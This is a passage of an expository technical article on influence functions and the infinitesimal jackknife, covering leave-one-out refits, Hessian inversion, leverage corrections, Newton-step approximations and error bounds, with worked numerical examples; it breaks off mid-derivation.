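# Infinitesimal jackknife and influence functions: approximating leave-one-out refits, and the cost of inverting the Hessian

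## Refitting a model without one data point

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if it were retrained without one of its training examples. Statisticians have known the same formulas since the early 1970s as the infinitesimal jackknife. The estimate requires no retraining, but it does require a calculation with the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a large neural network, this matrix is too large to store or invert. Much of the research on influence functions since 2017 has been about ways to avoid storing and inverting the full matrix, and about whether the resulting estimates still agree with actual retraining.

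### Fitting, gradients and curvature

Training a model usually means choosing its parameters so that its errors on a set of examples are small on average. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the $n$ training examples (an image with its label, say) and let $\theta$ be the list of $p$ parameters. A loss function $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on the example $z$. The fitted parameters are the ones that minimise the average loss:

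$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta).$$

Empirical risk minimisation fits a model by minimising the average loss over the data, which statisticians call the empirical risk. This describes linear and logistic regression exactly, but it describes neural networks less well because their training often stops before reaching a minimum.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the data are the five numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is a U-shaped curve in $\theta$ whose lowest point is at the mean of the data, 4. The gradient of the loss on each number is its slope, $\theta-x$. At $\theta=4$ the five slopes are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6, which sum to zero. The examples' gradients sum to zero at any smooth minimum of the average loss.

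Curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes as $\theta$ moves. In this example, each number contributes a curvature of 1 at every value of $\theta$. If we delete the 10, the remaining slopes at $\theta=4$ sum to 6, so 4 is no longer the minimum. Each of the four slopes falls by 1 when $\theta$ decreases by 1, so their sum reaches zero after $\theta$ decreases by 6/4, or 1.5. The new minimum is 2.5, which is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4. How far the fit moves depends on the gradient of the deleted example and the curvature from the remaining examples. For the same gradient, the minimum would move further if the curvature were smaller.

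With $p$ parameters the gradient becomes a list of $p$ slopes and the curvature becomes the Hessian, a $p$-by-$p$ matrix. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $j$ changes as parameter $k$ moves. For the average training loss at the fitted parameters,

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

With several parameters, the loss can curve steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another. Instead of dividing by the curvature, as in the one-parameter case, we multiply by the inverse of the Hessian $H$, which exists if the average loss curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, interpret the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points to a deletion. Deleting an example whose gradient lies along a flat direction has a large effect,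 because moving the parameters that way barely raises the average loss on the other examples. A model with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

### The leave-one-out refit and its uses

The leave-one-out refit $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is the model that results from training again on all the data except $z_i$:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{j\neq i} L(z_j,\theta).$$

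*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020) treats refitting without one data point as reweighting the data. Every example has a weight. The original fit sets all the weights to 1, and the refit changes one weight to 0. The fitted parameters are then a function of the weights, and we can differentiate them with respect to those weights.

Training objectives often include a penalty on large parameters. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so deleting an example removes a share of it, while Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, keep it outside the sum over examples, so deletion doesn't change it. The difference is small when $n$ is large, but anyone who compares an estimate with actual retraining has to use the same convention for both.

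Statisticians wanted leave-one-out refits mainly to estimate error on new data. The average training loss is too optimistic for this purpose, because the parameters were free to adapt to the very examples that now test them. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each example on the refit that never included it:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\hat\theta_{-i}).$$

For the five numbers, the average training loss is 5 and the cross-validated loss is about 7.8. In this simple case, a special formula gives 7.5 as an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on a new number. Cross-validation doesn't require such a formula and works for prediction rules of any complexity.

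Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, tested cross-validation on a linear rule for telling two classes apart, fitted to only 14 examples at a time. On average, the rule's error rate on its training data was about 0.10 below its true error rate, and the average cross-validation estimate of this gap was 0.091. But the individual estimates varied so much that they were a poor guide to the error of any particular fitted rule. Analysts also use cross-validated loss to choose between models and to set tuning parameters.

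In machine learning the more common purpose is to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Take a query, meaning a test example $z_q$ (or some other model output) whose dependence on the training data is of interest. The exact effect of deleting $z_i$ is

$$L(z_q,\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_q,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that deleting the example raises the query's loss, so the example supported the model's behaviour on the query. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, uses the same convention. Suppose the query is the number 3. The full fit of 4 gives it a loss of 0.5. Without the 10, the loss drops to 0.125, a change of −0.375, so the 10 was harmful. Without the 1, the fit moves up to 4.75 and the loss rises by about 1.03, so the 1 was helpful. These signs depend on the query as well as the training example, and both would be reversed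 for a query of 9.

### The cost of exact answers

Both uses require a refit for each of the $n$ examples. The refits do not depend on the query, so they can be reused for any number of queries, but as *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out, they still take $n$ trainings. Koh and Liang call this "prohibitively slow". One of their test cases, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images. At ten minutes per training, the refits would take one machine more than a year.

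Luo and colleagues instead measure the work in per-example gradients. If the model is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, one step on the full data requires $n$ gradients. One step of all the leave-one-out refits together requires on the order of $n^2$, because each refit has different parameter values, so gradients computed for one can't be reused in another. For the 55,000 digits, that is about three billion gradients per step.

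Linear regression escapes the problem. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to know how far the fitted coefficients move when an analyst deletes one observation, which on the face of it calls for $n+1$ regressions. An algebraic identity reduces these to one. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs $x_i$, and let $r_i$ be the residual of observation $i$, its observed value minus its fitted value. Then

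$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \hat\theta - \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the leverage of the observation, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the observation pulls the fit towards itself. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the regression on the full data. (In the example of the five numbers every leverage is 1/5, and the formula again moves the fit by 1.5 when the 10 goes.)

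Cook combined residual and leverage into a single distance between the fits with and without a data point, and applied it to employment data from 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error. But deleting 1951, which had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage, changed the coefficients most, moving them to the edge of their 35% confidence region.

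Cook's update is exact because squared error in a linear model has the same curvature at every parameter value. In logistic regression or a neural network, the curvature changes with the parameters, so a formula that uses only the original fit is generally only approximate.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$, $p$ | number of training examples; number of parameters |
| $z_i$, $z_q$ | a training example; the query |
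| $\hat\theta$, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ | parameters fitted to all the data; leave-one-out refit without $z_i$ |
| $L(z,\theta)$ | loss on a single example |
| $g_i$, $g_q$ | gradient of the loss on $z_i$ or on $z_q$, with respect to the parameters, at $\hat\theta$ |
| $H$ | Hessian of the average training loss at $\hat\theta$ |
| $\lambda$ | damping only: a positive number added to the diagonal of $H$, or of a substitute for it, to make inversion stable |

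### From the jackknife to machine learning

Statisticians first used leave-one-out refits to judge estimators. Efron and Gong credit Maurice Quenouille with using them to estimate bias in 1949, and John Tukey with using them to estimate standard errors in 1958. The procedure became known as the jackknife. For the five numbers, the leave-one-out means are 4.75, 4.5, 4.25, 4 and 2.5. The sum of their squared deviations from their own average, multiplied by $(n-1)/n$, is 2.5, and the square root gives a standard error of 1.58 for the mean. The textbook formula for the standard error of the mean gives the same value, but the jackknife can also be applied to estimators that have no such formula.

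Omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) instead reduced the observation's weight slightly and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. In the running example, lowering the weight of the 10 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the mean from 4 to about 3.88. Extrapolating from the derivative to a weight of zero predicts a fall of 1.2, but the actual fall is 1.5. The discrepancy is large with five data points, but it shrinks as $n$ grows and each observation accounts for less of the total.

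Jaeckel wanted to estimate variance and bias, not the effect of particular observations. He proved that, under smoothness conditions, the ordinary and the infinitesimal jackknife give the same variance estimate in large samples, and he thought the choice between them would probably depend on which was easier to compute. In the memorandum, he also worked out the derivative for a one-parameter estimator that solves an equation, as a minimiser of average loss does. The derivative is minus the observation's gradient divided by the average curvature.

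As Jaeckel noted, Frank Hampel had already defined this derivative in his 1968 doctoral thesis and called it the influence curve. Hampel was interested in robustness, meaning how badly a few wild observations can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes its subject as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". For the mean, the influence curve is the straight line $x-\hat\theta$. This line has no upper limit, which reflects the fact that one extreme value can move a mean any distance.

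Efron's *The jackknife, the bootstrap, and other resampling plans* (1982) brought together the jackknife, cross-validation and the bootstrap (which refits on random resamples of the data), with a chapter on the infinitesimal jackknife and another on the influence function. A year later, Efron and Gong stated that the infinitesimal jackknife, the empirical influence function and the delta method (an older way to approximate standard errors) are the same method. In 200 simulated samples of 14 points each, its standard errors for a correlation coefficient were much too small, and Efron and Gong recommended the ordinary jackknife to anyone unwilling to run the bootstrap.

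Other statisticians looked for methods that took less computation but stayed closer to an exact refit. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) traces approximations that take a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of a local parabola, back to at least 1981. In the early 1990s, Shao's *One-Step Jackknife for M-Estimators Computed Using Newton's Method* proposed jackknife estimates that avoid running an iterative fit $n$ times. According to Giordano and colleagues, statisticians mostly used the infinitesimal jackknife as a theoretical tool for proving results about large samples.

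Machine learning researchers took little notice of influence functions for decades. Koh and Liang brought them into wide use in the field with a 2017 paper, which took the derivative and the name "influence function" from the regression literature and applied the derivative to individual predictions. The closest earlier work they knew of was a 2016 method by Wojnowicz and colleagues for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression.

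The statistical and machine-learning names refer to the same derivative, the rate at which the fitted parameters change with the weight of one data point. An influence score multiplies that derivative by the query's gradient to estimate the effect on a prediction. Papers differ in the sign and scale of the score, since some report the effect of adding weight to an example and others the effect of removing it. If each example starts with weight $1/n$ in the average loss, removing one changes its weight by $-1/n$. *Under the Influence*, like many other papers, drops the constant factor $1/n$ from the score because it does not affect the ranking of the examples.

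## How the infinitesimal jackknife replaces refitting

The infinitesimal jackknife uses only the rate at which the fitted parameters change when an example's weight changes slightly, and we can calculate that rate from the original fit.

### Deriving the formula

Add to the average loss an extra amount $\varepsilon$ of the loss on $z_i$, and let the minimiser depend on $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z_i,\theta) \right\}.$$

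At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original fit, and at $\varepsilon=-1/n$ the extra term cancels $z_i$ exactly and gives the leave-one-out refit. Stephenson and Broderick (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees*, derive the rate of change by differentiating the condition that defines the minimum. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla_\theta L(z_j,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

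This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ varies, and its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. Now $\varepsilon$ appears there in two ways. It multiplies the gradient of $z_i$, and it also shifts the parameters at which we evaluate all the gradients. The product rule and the chain rule give

$$\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla^2_\theta L(z_j,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

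The second derivatives enter at this step, because moving the parameters changes every example's gradient. At $\varepsilon=0$ the bracket is the Hessian $H$ and the last term is $g_i$, which leaves $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + g_i = 0$. To solve for the derivative we multiply by the inverse:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

The last step treats $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ as a straight line and multiplies this slope by the weight change of $-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

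$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which the loss on $z_i$ rises fastest. Deleting the example shifts the parameters in that direction, adjusted for curvature, so the model usually fits the deleted example less well. For the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gradient for 10 is −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives the predicted fall of 1.2 that we found earlier.

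Every deletion uses the same Hessian. Giordano and colleagues point out that inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, but each new weighting of the data then takes only one matrix-vector multiplication. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ inside the bracket instead removes the deleted example's curvature and gives the Newton-step approximation, which generally needs a new inverse for each deletion. Neither approach is a problem for a small model. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to images of the ten digits, and its Hessian has about 61 million entries, few enough to store.

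A penalty outside the sum over examples adds its second derivatives to $H$ but nothing to $g_i$. The refit can then divide the remaining losses by $n$ or by $n-1$, and this choice slightly changes how much the penalty counts. Stephenson and Broderick consider the question of which to use unsettled, but probably unimportant when only one example is removed.

### The conditions on the fit

The derivation assumes training reached an exact minimum, where the average gradient is zero. If training stopped early, the average gradient at the fitted parameters isn't zero. A new training run could then end at different parameters even with the same data, and the formula has no term for that difference.

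Differentiating the gradient requires a loss with second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained on the hinge loss. This loss falls in a straight line until an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, then stays at zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore contained only the curvature of the penalty on large parameters, and the influence estimates were much too large. Koh and Liang then smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, keeping the same fitted parameters. For the 100 training points with the most influence on one misclassified test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95.

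Solving for the derivative requires an invertible Hessian. If the average loss is flat along some direction, the data do not determine where the fit should lie along it, so the derivative is not unique. This always happens in an unpenalised linear model with more parameters than examples, because each example adds curvature only along its own input vector. A penalty on the sum of squared parameters adds curvature in every direction, so with a convex loss the Hessian is always invertible, as Stephenson and Broderick note.

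When the loss is smooth and the Hessian is invertible at an exact minimum, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ is differentiable near $\varepsilon=0$. Large neural networks generally don't meet all of these conditions.

### From parameters to predictions

Usually we want the effect on a query and not on the parameters themselves. The chain rule gives the rate at which the query's loss changes with the weight of $z_i$, which is $g_q^\top \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Multiplying again by $-1/n$,

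$$L(z_q,\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_q,\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The influence score is the right-hand side without the constant:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

As with the exact effect, a positive score means the example helps on the query. Koh and Liang define their score as the effect of adding weight to the example, which flips the sign, so helpful examples have negative scores in their notation. To measure the effect on another output, such as the probability of a particular label, we replace $g_q$ with the gradient of that output.

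The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so the training examples' scores for any query also sum to zero, provided that any penalty is part of each example's loss. Unless every score is zero, some examples are helpful and others harmful. A negative score is therefore only weak evidence that something is wrong with an example, because the example may just be less useful for this query than the average one.

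An example's score on itself, $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, estimates how much worse the model would do on that example if it hadn't been trained on it. The score is never negative when the loss curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang used this self-influence to look for labelling errors. They flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam filter's training data, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence, highest first. This repaired the data with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or in order of training loss.

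### What the inverse Hessian contributes

Without $H^{-1}$, the score would be the plain product $g_q^\top g_i$, which is positive whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. For a training gradient of $(1, 1)$ and a query gradient of $(1, -0.05)$, the plain product is 0.95, which would mark the training example as helpful. The other data constrain the first parameter tightly and the second only weakly, so deleting the example would mostly move the second, where the query gradient is small but has the opposite sign to the training gradient. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this by turning the training gradient into $(0.1, 10)$, and the score becomes $0.1-0.5=-0.4$.

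Koh and Liang found the same reversal in real data. They trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and computed the influence of the training images on a test image of a 7. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the score in this model is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_q) = y_q\,y_i\,s_q\,s_i\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_q$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label for each image. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian the product $x_q^\top x_i$ can't be negative either, and the labels alone decide the sign. Every training 7 then counted as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. One of them looked so different from the test image, as far as the model was concerned, that training on it made the model less confident that the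 test image was a 7.

The factor $s_i$ also matters. When Koh and Liang dropped it, many images that the model already classified confidently appeared to have a large influence, though their full scores were close to zero. These comparisons used the full score as the reference, so they show how much each factor matters, but not whether the full score is right. To test the full score, Koh and Liang retrained a logistic regression classifier for the ten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

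### A regression worked in full

Take a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, and fit it to four points with $x=(1,1,1,3)$ and $y=(1,1,1,6)$, using half the squared error as the loss. The first three points call for a slope of 1 and the fourth for a slope of 2. The fit is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{21}{12} = 1.75.$$

The gradient for point $i$ is $-x_i(y_i-\hat\theta x_i)$, which is 0.75 for each of the first three points and −2.25 for the fourth. The Hessian is the average of $x_i^2$ over the four points, so $H=12/4=3$.

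Without the fourth point, the infinitesimal jackknife predicts a slope of $1.75+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{-2.25}{3}=1.5625$. The exact refit gives 1.00, because the remaining points lie on a line with that slope. Without the first point, the prediction is $1.75+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{0.75}{3}=1.8125$, and the exact refit gives $20/11$, or about 1.818.

| Point removed | Leverage | Exact refit | Infinitesimal jackknife | Share of the true change |
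|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ($x=1$, $y=1$) | 1/12 | 1.818 | 1.8125 | 11/12 |
| Fourth ($x=3$, $y=6$) | 3/4 | 1.00 | 1.5625 | 1/4 |

The estimate has the right direction both times, but it captures nearly all of the change from removing the first point and only a quarter of the change from removing the fourth. If the fourth point has a weight $w$ that falls from 1 to 0, the fitted slope is $(3+18w)/(3+9w)$. The slope changes at a rate of 0.1875 per unit of weight near $w=1$ and at a rate of 3 near $w=0$, sixteen times as fast. This happens because the fourth point supplies 9 of the 12 units of curvature, and the slope changes faster as the curvature falls. The infinitesimal jackknife keeps the curvature at its original value, so it underestimates the change.

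Predicting the loss on a query requires a second linear approximation. Suppose the query is $x=2$, $y=3$, which a slope of 1.5 would fit perfectly. Its loss under the original fit is 0.125 and its gradient is 1, so the influence scores are 0.25 for each of the first three points and −0.75 for the fourth. Dividing by 4, we predict that removing the first point raises the loss by 0.0625, and the actual rise is 0.077. For the fourth point we predict a fall of 0.1875, but the loss rises by 0.375. The refit moves past 1.5, the best slope for the query, to 1.00, and a linear approximation to the loss cannot capture this overshoot.

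### Leverage and the missing share

The shares in the table follow a general rule. In least squares with half the squared error as the loss, $g_i=-x_ir_i$ and $H=X^\top X/n$, so the infinitesimal jackknife predicts

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i.$$

This is Cook's exact update without the division by $1-h_i$, so the predicted change is $(1-h_i)$ times the true one for every coefficient and for every prediction that is linear in the coefficients. Dividing by $1-h_i$ is the same as multiplying by the series $1+h_i+h_i^2+\cdots$, and the infinitesimal jackknife keeps only the 1. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that each further term corresponds to one more order of the expansion in the weight. For the fourth point, expanding through the first, second and third orders gives changes of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.43, while the true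 change is 0.75.

Leverage is also the rate at which a point's fitted value changes with its own observed value. If the fourth $y$ rises by 1, the fitted value at $x=3$ rises by 0.75. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that leverages average $p/n$, so the underestimate becomes serious when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples. One spam dataset used in *Rescaled Influence Functions* has 3,294 features and 4,137 emails. An unpenalised linear regression on this dataset would have an average leverage of about 0.8, and the infinitesimal jackknife would miss most of the effect of a typical deletion.

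The infinitesimal jackknife's estimate is useless for an observation with a leverage of exactly 1. An observation has this leverage, for example, when a regression includes a separate coefficient for one country and the data contain only that observation from it. The fit passes exactly through the observation, so its residual and gradient are zero, and the infinitesimal jackknife predicts that removing it changes nothing. But without the observation, nothing determines the country's coefficient, so the refit has no unique solution.

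The missing factor can change the ranking of points only when their leverages differ. For example, a point with a predicted effect of 0.20 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 0.22, while one with a predicted effect of 0.15 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of 0.30. Hu and colleagues constructed regression data in which removing the point with the highest leverage changed the prediction most, even though another point had the highest influence estimate. They conclude that estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be misleading for the extreme points, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

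*Rescaled Influence Functions* extends the leverage correction to logistic regression, dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$ with

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top (nH)^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability. The result is no longer exact, because the curvature of the other examples also changes as the parameters move. In one test, a mislabelled image went into the training data of a classifier for trucks and cars. The uncorrected formula tended to underestimate how much removing the image would change the model's output for it, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, describe the same tendency more generally: influence functions appear to capture the qualitative effect of a deletion but often understate its size, especially in high dimensions.

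The gap is widest for a point's effect on its own loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a paper on whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data, works out this case for least squares. If the loss is half the squared error, the predicted rise in the point's own loss is $r_i^2h_i$, or 0.42 for the fourth point. Using the curvature of the remaining data replaces $h_i$ with $h_i/(1-h_i)$ and raises the estimate to 1.69. The rest of the error comes from treating the loss as linear. Including its second-order term gives the true value of 4.22, ten times the original estimate.

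Some changes to the data avoid this error. Koh and Liang also use the formula to predict what happens when an example is altered instead of removed, by shifting a weight of $1/n$ from the old version to the new one. The predicted change in the parameters is then $\tfrac1n H^{-1}(g_i-g_i')$, where $g_i'$ is the gradient of the altered example. Suppose the 6 in the regression was a recording error for 3. The gradient of the corrected point is 6.75, and the formula predicts a slope of $1.75+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{-2.25-6.75}{3}=1.00$. Refitting gives exactly the same slope, even though the point has a leverage of 3/4, because the curvature in least squares depends only on the inputs and correcting an output doesn't change it.

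## Error bounds for smooth convex models

The infinitesimal jackknife keeps the removed example's curvature in the Hessian, while the Newton-step approximation subtracts it. When the loss is smooth and convex, both estimates have proven bounds on their error relative to the actual refit. These bounds depend mostly on how strongly the loss curves and on the number of parameters per example.

### The Newton step

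Let $H_i=\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ be the Hessian of the deleted example's own loss. The two estimates of the refit are

$$\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{IJ}}_{-i}=\hat\theta+\frac1n H^{-1}g_i,\qquad \hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{NS}}_{-i}=\hat\theta+\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n H_i\Big)^{-1}g_i.$$

The second formula is one step of Newton's method, starting at $\hat\theta$, on the loss over the remaining examples. Each step moves to the minimum of a quadratic that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the current point. The gradients of all the examples sum to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the loss over the remaining examples has gradient $-g_i/n$ there. Its Hessian is $H-H_i/n$.

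If the loss is quadratic, the Newton step lands exactly on the minimum, so it gives the exact least-squares refit at any leverage below 1. For the high-leverage point in the earlier regression, it gives the true slope of 1.00, where the infinitesimal jackknife gave 1.5625.

The Newton step inverts a new matrix for each deletion, so it takes on the order of $np^3$ operations, compared with $p^3+np^2$ for the infinitesimal jackknife, according to Stephenson and Broderick. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 parameters, the first figure is about 900 times the second.

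In many models this difference nearly disappears. In linear, logistic and Poisson regression, the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through the single number $x_i^\top\theta$. If $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that number, then $g_i=\ell_i'x_i$ and $H_i=\ell_i''x_ix_i^\top$, a matrix of rank one. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change in terms of the old inverse. Here it gives

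$$\Big(H-\frac{\ell_i''}{n}x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}x_i=\frac{H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\ell_i''\,x_i^\top(nH)^{-1}x_i,$$

so that

$$\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{NS}}_{-i}=\hat\theta+\frac{1}{1-h_i}\cdot\frac1nH^{-1}g_i.$$

For least squares, $h_i$ is the leverage and the formula is Cook's update. For logistic regression, the formula gives the rescaled estimate from the previous section, so rescaling and the Newton step agree when we delete a single point. The amount of computation falls to $p^3+np^2$, the same as for the infinitesimal jackknife. In *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions*, Stephenson, Udell and Broderick (2020) recommend the Newton step for models of this kind but note that the shortcut may not work for other models or for other ways of reweighting the data, such as the bootstrap.

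### Why the error shrinks as $1/n^2$

Suppose 80% of the observations are ones and the rest are zeros, and a logistic regression with no inputs estimates a single parameter, the log-odds of a one. The fitted value is $\ln 4$, or about 1.386. Deleting one of the zeros raises it.

| $n$ | True change | Infinitesimal jackknife | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6931 | 0.5000 | 0.5556 |
| 100 | 0.05129 | 0.05000 | 0.05051 |
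| 1,000 | 0.0050125 | 0.0050000 | 0.0050050 |

As the number of observations increases from 100 to 1,000, the true change falls about tenfold and the errors of both approximations fall about a hundredfold. The Newton step removes less than half of the infinitesimal jackknife's error. As the log-odds rise, the curvature of the other observations' losses falls, and neither method accounts for this.

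To see where the rate comes from, suppose that the loss on the remaining examples, divided by $n$, has curvature of at least $c$ in every direction. Its gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $-g_i/n$, so the refit can be no further away than $\|g_i\|/(nc)$. The Newton step treats the Hessian as constant over that distance. If the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the quadratic's gradient at the refit is wrong by at most $M/2$ times the squared distance. Dividing by the curvature turns this into an error in the parameters:

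$$\big\|\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{NS}}_{-i}-\hat\theta_{-i}\big\|\;\le\;\frac{M}{2c}\left(\frac{\|g_i\|}{nc}\right)^2=\frac{M\,\|g_i\|^2}{2c^3n^2}.$$

Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, prove the corresponding theorem for cross-validation. Let ACV, for approximate cross-validation, be the cross-validated loss with a Newton step in place of each refit. For a single model, their bound is essentially

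$$|\mathrm{ACV}-\mathrm{CV}|\;\le\;\frac{M}{2c^3n^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|^3\;+\;\text{terms of order } \frac{1}{n^3}\text{ and }\frac{1}{n^4}.$$

The curvature assumption keeps each refit close to the original fit. The gradient assumption limits the average cubed length of the gradients, so a few examples may have large gradients as long as they don't dominate the average. A Lipschitz Hessian, meaning one with a finite $M$, keeps the quadratic approximation accurate between the fit and the refit. In least squares, $M$ is zero and so is the bound. If the curvature $c$ halves and nothing else changes, the leading term grows eightfold.

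A second theorem bounds the difference between the Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife. The bound's leading term is the average of $K_i\|g_i\|^2/(c^2n^2)$, where $K_i$ is the largest curvature of the loss on example $i$. The infinitesimal jackknife's cross-validation error is therefore also of order $1/n^2$. This term doesn't contain $M$, so it remains for least squares, where the Newton step is exact but the infinitesimal jackknife isn't.

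If an approximation is accurate at one penalty strength but poor at another, an analyst could choose the wrong strength. Wilson and colleagues prove their bounds for all penalty strengths at once. Under further conditions, choosing the strength by approximate rather than exact cross-validation changes the fitted parameters by at most order $1/n$. This difference is usually small compared with the parameters' sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

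Unpenalized logistic regression doesn't meet the curvature assumption everywhere, because its loss flattens out as the parameters grow. Proofs before 2025 generally assumed strong curvature over the whole parameter space or close to the refit, whose location is unknown. Rubinstein and Hopkins require strong curvature only in a neighbourhood of the Newton step. If the loss on the remaining data has enough curvature in that neighbourhood, and its Hessian doesn't change too fast there, then the loss has a minimum nearby, which is the refit if the loss is convex.

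### Finite-sample bounds and higher orders

Giordano and colleagues bound the infinitesimal jackknife's error by $C\delta^2$ for any reweighting of the data, provided $\delta$ is small enough. Here $\delta$ measures how much the new weights can change the average gradient and the average Hessian anywhere in the parameter region, and $C$ grows with the cube of the largest inverse curvature. An analyst can in principle calculate all of the bound's constants from the dataset.

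If the gradients are bounded by a constant, deleting one example gives a $\delta$ of order $1/n$ and an error of order $1/n^2$. Gradients are often unbounded, however. When a model estimates the mean of normally distributed data, for example, the largest gradient grows with $n$, although the average squared gradient converges. If only such averages are bounded, $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the guaranteed error is of order $1/n$.

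The same paper compared the infinitesimal jackknife with exact cross-validation in logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 inputs. Over 50 simulated datasets, the approximation consistently gave a lower error estimate, but the difference was small compared with either method's correction to the training error. In logistic regression, the approximation took roughly a tenth of the time.

A larger test clustered 1,000 mouse genes by their activity over 14 time points, using a model with about 39,000 parameters. The original fit took 42 seconds and computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds. The Hessian was mostly zeros, so inverting it took almost no time. Exact cross-validation took about as long as computing the Hessian when the model was simple and few time points were left out, and up to ten times as long in the larger runs. The infinitesimal jackknife's error estimate was again too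 low, but it differed from exact cross-validation by no more than exact cross-validation differed from the test error.

We can also extend the expansion in the weights beyond its first term. Let $d=\frac1nH^{-1}g_i$ be the infinitesimal jackknife's predicted change. Differentiating the condition for the minimum a second time gives

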